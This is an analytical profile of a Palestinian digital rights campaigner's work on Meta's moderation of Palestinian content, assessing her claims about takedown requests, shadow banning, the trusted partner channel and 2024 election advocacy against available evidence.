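Shtaya's figure of "hundreds of thousands" of requests looks doubtful for the period before the war. The unit sent close to 20,000 requests in 2019. At that rate it would have needed ten years to reach 200,000, and by Shtaya's account it had existed for nine when she gave the interview. The total could be right if requests rose steeply after October 2023, but she didn't give a source for it.

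Even an accurate acceptance rate wouldn't show whether Meta was deferring to Israel, because the unit may mostly report posts that clearly break the rules. Outsiders would need to see the requests, or at least reliable counts. BSR recommended that Meta publish the number of requests it receives. Meta agreed in 2022, but in 2025 it still listed the work as "in progress" and said it lacked consistent systems for recording the requests (Meta, 2025). Shtaya's complaint about secrecy is hard to dispute on this point.

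### Is Meta shadow banning Palestinians?

A removed post usually leaves evidence, because the user can see that it is gone and can appeal, and Meta sometimes admits a mistake. Human Rights Watch documented 1,050 cases of what it considered undue censorship of Palestine-related content on Instagram and Facebook in late 2023. The cases weren't a representative sample, but researchers could examine them individually.

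Shadow banning means reducing how many people see an account or post without removing it or telling the user. Meta can do this. According to BSR, Meta's penalties for breaking its rules included showing a user's posts lower in other people's feeds without notifying the user. But outsiders can't easily establish why a particular post reached few people.

Shtaya believes that Meta has shadow banned her Instagram account. She told Front Line Defenders that people have to type her full name to find it. She said a selfie in her stories might get a few thousand views, while a video explaining shadow banning gets about 100. When she raised the matter, she got no proper answer. Meta had previously told campaigners that its systems favour original content over reshared posts, but she makes her own videos.

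Her search problem closely matches a penalty BSR described, under which people must enter an account's exact name to find it. Meta was supposed to notify users of this penalty. The view counts are weaker evidence, since Meta might respond that people prefer selfies. Shtaya points out that viewers don't know what a story contains until they open it, but a ranking system based on her followers' preferences could produce the same gap in views.

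In October 2023, Engadget's *Meta is temporarily changing Facebook comment settings amid Israel-Hamas war* reported a wave of similar complaints about Instagram. Meta responded, according to Fox Business, that it applied its policies equally around the world and that there was "no truth to the suggestion that we are deliberately suppressing voice". This denies intent but leaves open whether Meta's systems unintentionally reduced the reach of Palestinian posts. BSR had found possible explanations of that kind for May 2021, including two Instagram faults and a temporary measure that made all heavily reshared content less visible.

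Later evidence goes beyond individual accounts. The BBC found a steep drop in audience engagement for newsrooms in the West Bank and Gaza after October 2023, according to Middle East Eye. The BBC also saw leaked documents showing that Instagram had moderated Palestinians' comments more aggressively, The Canary reported. A drop across many outlets is harder to explain by one person's choice of content, but engagement figures alone can't identify the cause.

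### Do people in rich countries get better protection?

In *Tainted Narratives*, Shtaya contrasts the platforms' conduct during the Gaza war with their quick action after the storming of the US Capitol and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. She suspects that companies invest according to market size rather than the risk to users. Her main evidence is that advertisers spent about $319 million on social media in Israel in 2021, more than in Palestine, Jordan and Egypt combined, and that 95% of it went to Meta's platforms.

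Israel does seem to have unusual access to Meta. The Intercept (2024) reported that Israel had its own high-level policy contact there, while users across the Middle East and North Africa shared one policy director. Advertising money may help to explain Israel's influence, but it doesn't explain why Meta lacked a Hebrew classifier. If the money bought good moderation, Meta should have handled Hebrew well, and Shtaya's other main complaint is that it didn't.

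Shtaya gave Front Line Defenders a better explanation, which is that companies do more where the law can hold them accountable. The European Union makes them disclose how many moderators they have for each language, and she said campaigners in her region had never managed to get those numbers from Meta.

She also overstates the contrast with Ukraine when she writes that the companies neglected disinformation and incitement in the Gaza war. Within a week of the Hamas attack, Meta announced a special operations centre and more reviewers for Hebrew and Arabic. These measures may not have been enough, but her article doesn't compare them with the staff or money Meta devoted to Ukraine.

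### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would focus enforcement on illegal content and the most serious violations, and it relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. This could reduce wrongful removals, but Cristiano warns that Palestinians could be worse off if Meta weakens protection against hatred while still aggressively enforcing its rules on dangerous organisations. The rules on dangerous organisations accounted for 57% of the cases in his study in which researchers could identify a policy.

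In its last update on the BSR review, in December 2025, Meta said it had fully implemented 16 of the 21 recommendations. One improvement was a system, launched in November 2024, that sends Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect. However, Meta dropped plans to track hateful content by the group it targets, citing limited resources. That data would have helped test Shtaya's claim that Meta tolerates hatred of Palestinians.

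Cristiano, a researcher at Utrecht University, analysed 3,520 complaints that Facebook and Instagram users had sent to 7amleh between 2021 and 2025. Meta reversed its decision in 926 cases after 7amleh intervened, and didn't respond to almost half of the organisation's 2,828 appeals. Complaints about shadow banning rose from two before 7 October 2023 to 56 afterwards. Cristiano thinks the true number is higher because users can rarely detect shadow banning. Growing awareness of the practice could also account for some of the rise.

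The reversals are strong evidence that Meta kept making mistakes that affected Palestinians. But everyone in the dataset believed Meta had treated them wrongly, and only 620 cases came with screenshots of both the decision and the content behind it. Cristiano acknowledges that such data can't show whether Meta is more likely to wrongly moderate Palestinian content than other content. He still calls the pattern "intentional erasure", which his data can't establish and which contradicts BSR's finding for 2021. Novara Media asked Meta for comment on the study, but its report, Kishtwari's *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds* (2026), includes no reply.

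## How has she campaigned, and what came of it?

At 7amleh, Shtaya worked on individual removals and the rules behind them. At Digital Action she has worked mostly on the rules, as part of a worldwide coalition. The individual cases have produced the clearest results, although she sees them as firefighting. The coalition got little of what it asked for around the 2024 elections. The changes at Meta that she counts as successes followed pressure from many groups and from the Oversight Board.

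### Meta's trusted partner channel

The work usually starts when a user complains to 7amleh that a platform has removed a post or an account. 7amleh records the case and takes it up with the company. It later uses these records as evidence when it argues for a change in policy.

Meta gives selected organisations, which it calls trusted partners, a reporting channel separate from that of ordinary users. It had 465 partners in 122 countries in February 2023, according to *Safety at Stake* (2023), a review by Internews, a media-development organisation that is itself a partner. The partners report death threats, incitement and hacked accounts as well as wrongful removals, and Meta doesn't pay them. 7amleh is one of these partners, according to The Intercept's *Anti-Palestinian Hate on Social Media Is Growing, Says a Facebook Partner* (2023).

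Internews gathered the experiences of 24 partners. Almost all of those it interviewed had at some point waited more than a month for a response from Meta, and Internews itself once waited 232 days. After the Russian invasion, partners in Ukraine typically heard back within 72 hours, while partners in Ethiopia regularly waited weeks or months. Some people got better results by messaging a personal contact at Meta on WhatsApp or Signal.

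Meta's own figures look much better. Its *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025) gives a median turnaround of 1.02 days in the second quarter of 2022 and 0.87 days two years later. The share of cases resolved within five days rose from 69% to 81%, even though partners were reporting four times as much content.

Both accounts can be true. The median wait can be one day even if some waits are very long, and nearly a third of cases in that 2022 quarter took more than five days. Internews also had a small sample, drawn from its own contacts. Neither source establishes how well the channel works for Palestinians, because Meta groups Western Asia with the rest of the continent. Meta's figures also measure how fast it answered, not how often it agreed with the partner.

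### The AlQastal case

On Friday 15 April 2022, Israeli forces raided the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, and more than 150 people were hurt. AlQastal, a local news outlet, covered the raid as it happened. The next day it announced that Facebook had deleted its Arabic page without warning, and it accused the company of yielding to Israeli pressure. Middle East Eye reported in *Facebook briefly suspends Palestinian news page following al-Aqsa raid coverage* that the page was back within hours, and it found no clear reason for the removal.

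Shtaya later told an interviewer that 7amleh had reported the removal and "we were able to restore it", as the Palestine Chronicle recorded. AlQastal credited "friends and lovers of al-Aqsa", who had not abandoned it. Activists had also started an online campaign that Saturday, according to 7amleh's press digest for *15 - 21 April, 2022*. The digest doesn't mention 7amleh intervening, but the item only summarises another news site's article, so the omission doesn't contradict Shtaya.

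Facebook may have restored the page because of 7amleh's report, because of the public protest, or because its own staff noticed a mistake. The speed of the reversal fits all three explanations. 7amleh probably helped, but there is no way to tell whether the page would have stayed down without its help. Shtaya did not say that she handled the report herself.

AlQastal's page was quickly restored, but the outlet said it had lost thousands of followers because of the deletion. It was also without its page during one of the biggest stories of its year. The New Arab (2021) reported that Facebook had already blocked AlQastal and another Jerusalem outlet, Maydan al-Quds, in November 2021. Maydan al-Quds had more than a million followers, and Middle East Eye reported that the ban forced it to shut down its operations in the city.

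7amleh got about a third of the posts it reported in 2022 restored, according to 24FM, a Palestinian broadcaster that sought the organisation's help after losing a page. That is close to the rate in Cristiano's data for 2021 to 2025. 7amleh has continued to use the method since Shtaya left. In January 2026, it took the case of Bisan Odeh, a well-known Gaza journalist, directly to TikTok and got her account restored the same day. Such results seem to depend more on the organisation's contacts than on any one campaigner.

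### Why she calls it firefighting

Shtaya told Front Line Defenders that the trusted partner programme was "neither efficient nor appropriate, especially in times of genocide", her term for the war in Gaza. She objects that it leaves unpaid campaigners to find problems after the harm has begun. She wants companies to hire more moderators who understand the local context and to prepare before a crisis. She said campaigners warned Meta after May 2021 that the same thing could happen again, and that Meta assured them it was ready.

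A private channel also lasts only as long as the company wants it to. She said Twitter stopped responding to civil society after Elon Musk took over.

She is also sceptical of the tricks people use to get around moderation, such as putting dots or spaces inside the word "Palestine" or replacing it with a watermelon symbol. Shtaya expects the software to start recognising these substitutes, so the benefit won't last. The tricks also make it harder for people to document a war, because a search for "Palestine" may return only old material if new posts don't contain the word. She is more supportive of posting a selfie between political posts, which doesn't make anything harder to find.

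She favors regulation because she thinks companies neglect users who bring them neither legal risk nor advertising money. She points out that human rights defenders don't usually pay to promote their posts, while influencers' food and travel videos make money for the platforms.

It is hard to decide who should regulate platforms. Shtaya says governments in the Middle East and North Africa use vague laws against their critics, so giving those governments more power over platforms could increase censorship. The Global Coalition for Tech Justice, which she works with, argues in *Campaign asks for the 2024 Year of Democracy campaign* that where a government is oppressive, regulators in the company's home country should take the lead. For Meta and Google that means the United States, so Palestinian users would depend on a government they can't vote for.

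### Stricter rules for political leaders

Shtaya's most disputable proposal is that political leaders should face an "extra layer of censorship" on platforms. She told Front Line Defenders that this is because they shape policy and can polarise whole communities. Platforms have sometimes done the opposite, exempting politicians from rules that bind other users and arguing that people should be able to hear what their leaders say.

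She has a point that a minister who calls for a town's destruction can do more harm than an anonymous user who writes the same words. But voters and courts need to know what leaders say, and a deleted post is harder to hold against its author. Companies would also have to decide what counts as incitement, a vague term that she doesn't trust governments to apply.

As her main example, she said Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had shared an AI-generated picture of a child's burned body. This doesn't help her case, because she gave no evidence that the picture was fake and the claim is disputed.

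The Global Coalition for Tech Justice makes the milder demand that companies apply their ordinary user-protection rules to politicians and fact-check political advertisements. That would end the special treatment Shtaya complains about without holding elected officials to a stricter standard.

### Changes in Meta's policy

At Meta, the BSR review and the new rule on the word "shaheed" come closest to the long-term change she wants. When Meta admitted that the word topped its list for removals, she saw the "fruits" of years of work. She can fairly claim a part in that work, but many organisations made the same complaints, and the Oversight Board made a formal recommendation to Meta in both cases.

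### The 2024 election campaign

Digital Action convenes the Global Coalition for Tech Justice, which had more than 200 member organisations and experts by 2024. In July 2023 the coalition wrote to Meta, Google, TikTok and X about the elections due in some 65 countries in 2024. It planned to launch a public campaign that September, according to Open Government Partnership's *Five Asks from Global Coalition for Tech Justice to Big Tech Companies*.

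The coalition's central demand was a published plan for every country holding an election, with spending in proportion to the risk of harm rather than the size of the market. It also asked companies to:

- publish the number of moderators for each language and dialect
- disclose government requests to suppress speech
- keep protections in place after polling day
- give researchers access to data.

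Shtaya had long asked Meta for the moderator numbers and was still asking in April 2024, when she spoke for the coalition in TIME. At least 160 groups had just said in a joint letter that companies had failed to act. She said the platforms' election announcements were often vague and that some focused disproportionately on the United States, where the companies face legal and political consequences. She also cited the watchdog Free Press's finding that Meta, Twitter and YouTube had dropped 17 policies against hate speech and disinformation in a year.

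TikTok pointed TIME to separate posts on seven elections, including those in Indonesia, Bangladesh and Pakistan. Google cited its statements on the United States, India and Europe, and Meta cited its own on India, the European Union, Brazil and South Africa. X didn't reply. Digital Action's interim co-director, Pardal (2024), claimed in *Securing Big Tech Disclosures in 2024's Year of Democracy* that TikTok's blog posts on the 2024 elections dealt only with the American one, which is hard to reconcile with TikTok's list. Shtaya's complaint was narrower and holds up better, because a post about a country's election can still leave out how many moderators speak its languages.

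When the companies didn't give way, the coalition turned to their investors and advertisers. Pardal asked investors to demand the same disclosures. In June 2024, the Global Coalition for Tech Justice (2024) appealed to advertisers, calling the companies' response "totally inadequate". It cited a survey in which almost 90% of British consumers said they would buy less from a brand whose advertisements appeared beside racist or hateful content. Survey answers don't always match what people buy, but the approach follows from Shtaya's view that companies respond to money. The published signatories were campaign groups and individuals, and none was a major advertiser.

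The appeal also said that AI-generated content had helped an alleged human rights abuser become president of Indonesia, but it didn't show that the content had changed any votes.

One demand clearly failed. The coalition had asked Meta to reinvest in CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to track what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2024 Meta announced it would close the tool that August. Digital Action and the coalition signed Mozilla's *Open Letter To Meta* in protest, but Meta still closed CrowdTangle.

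Shtaya's role in this work is only partly documented. She spoke for the campaign, and as corporate engagement lead she presumably dealt with the companies. But Digital Action also had a global campaigns manager, named in Open Government Partnership's *Bruna Martins dos Santos*, and Pardal oversaw all its campaigns. Digital Action's *Team*, an undated staff page, lists separate campaign directors for sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America. The appeal to advertisers is not credited to any individual.

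### Meta's retreat from fact-checking

On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers, beginning in the United States. He said Meta's automated systems had made too many mistakes and censored too much. Shtaya had said much the same about Palestinian posts for years, but she didn't welcome the change. Two days later, in TRT World's *Meta says it will end fact-checking* (2025), she said Meta was calling regulation "censorship" to put profits before safety. She added that its advertising system had a history of allowing hateful content.

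Some evidence supports the point about advertising. TIME described a 2023 test in South Africa by two campaign groups, in which Facebook, TikTok and YouTube approved ten non-English advertisements that broke their own rules on hate speech. However, the test didn't involve content about Palestinians.

In an open letter, the coalition went further and urged the Oversight Board's members to resign, saying Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight", according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The Board carried on, and in April 2025 it criticised Meta for making the changes "hastily" and told the company to address the risks to human rights, as reported in Arab News' *Oversight board voices concern about Meta nixing fact checks* (2025). Meta doesn't have to follow such recommendations.

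A mass resignation would have embarrassed Meta, but campaigners would also have lost an ally that had helped them win both of those earlier changes. Shtaya's employer convened the coalition, but nothing public shows whether she helped write the letter or agreed with it.

### Speaking to the press

Shtaya's longer interviews are mostly about surveillance. One, a conversation with the analyst Yara Hawari, appears in Al-Shabaka's *Focus On* collection on Palestinian digital rights. News reporters more often want a short comment on content moderation, and she usually gives them a campaigner's view of a new report or company decision.

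In March 2023, she told The Intercept that a 10% rise in violent speech against Arabs and Palestinians was "alarming". The figure came from her employer, 7amleh, which had analysed Israeli users' posts containing words such as "Arabs" and "Palestinians". 2022 was an unusually violent year, so Israelis may have written more about Palestinians overall, and the number of hateful posts could have risen even if their share of the total didn't.

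A year later, she spoke to TIME about voters around the world and didn't mention Palestine. Working for Digital Action let her make her old complaint about unequal protection on behalf of a much larger group.
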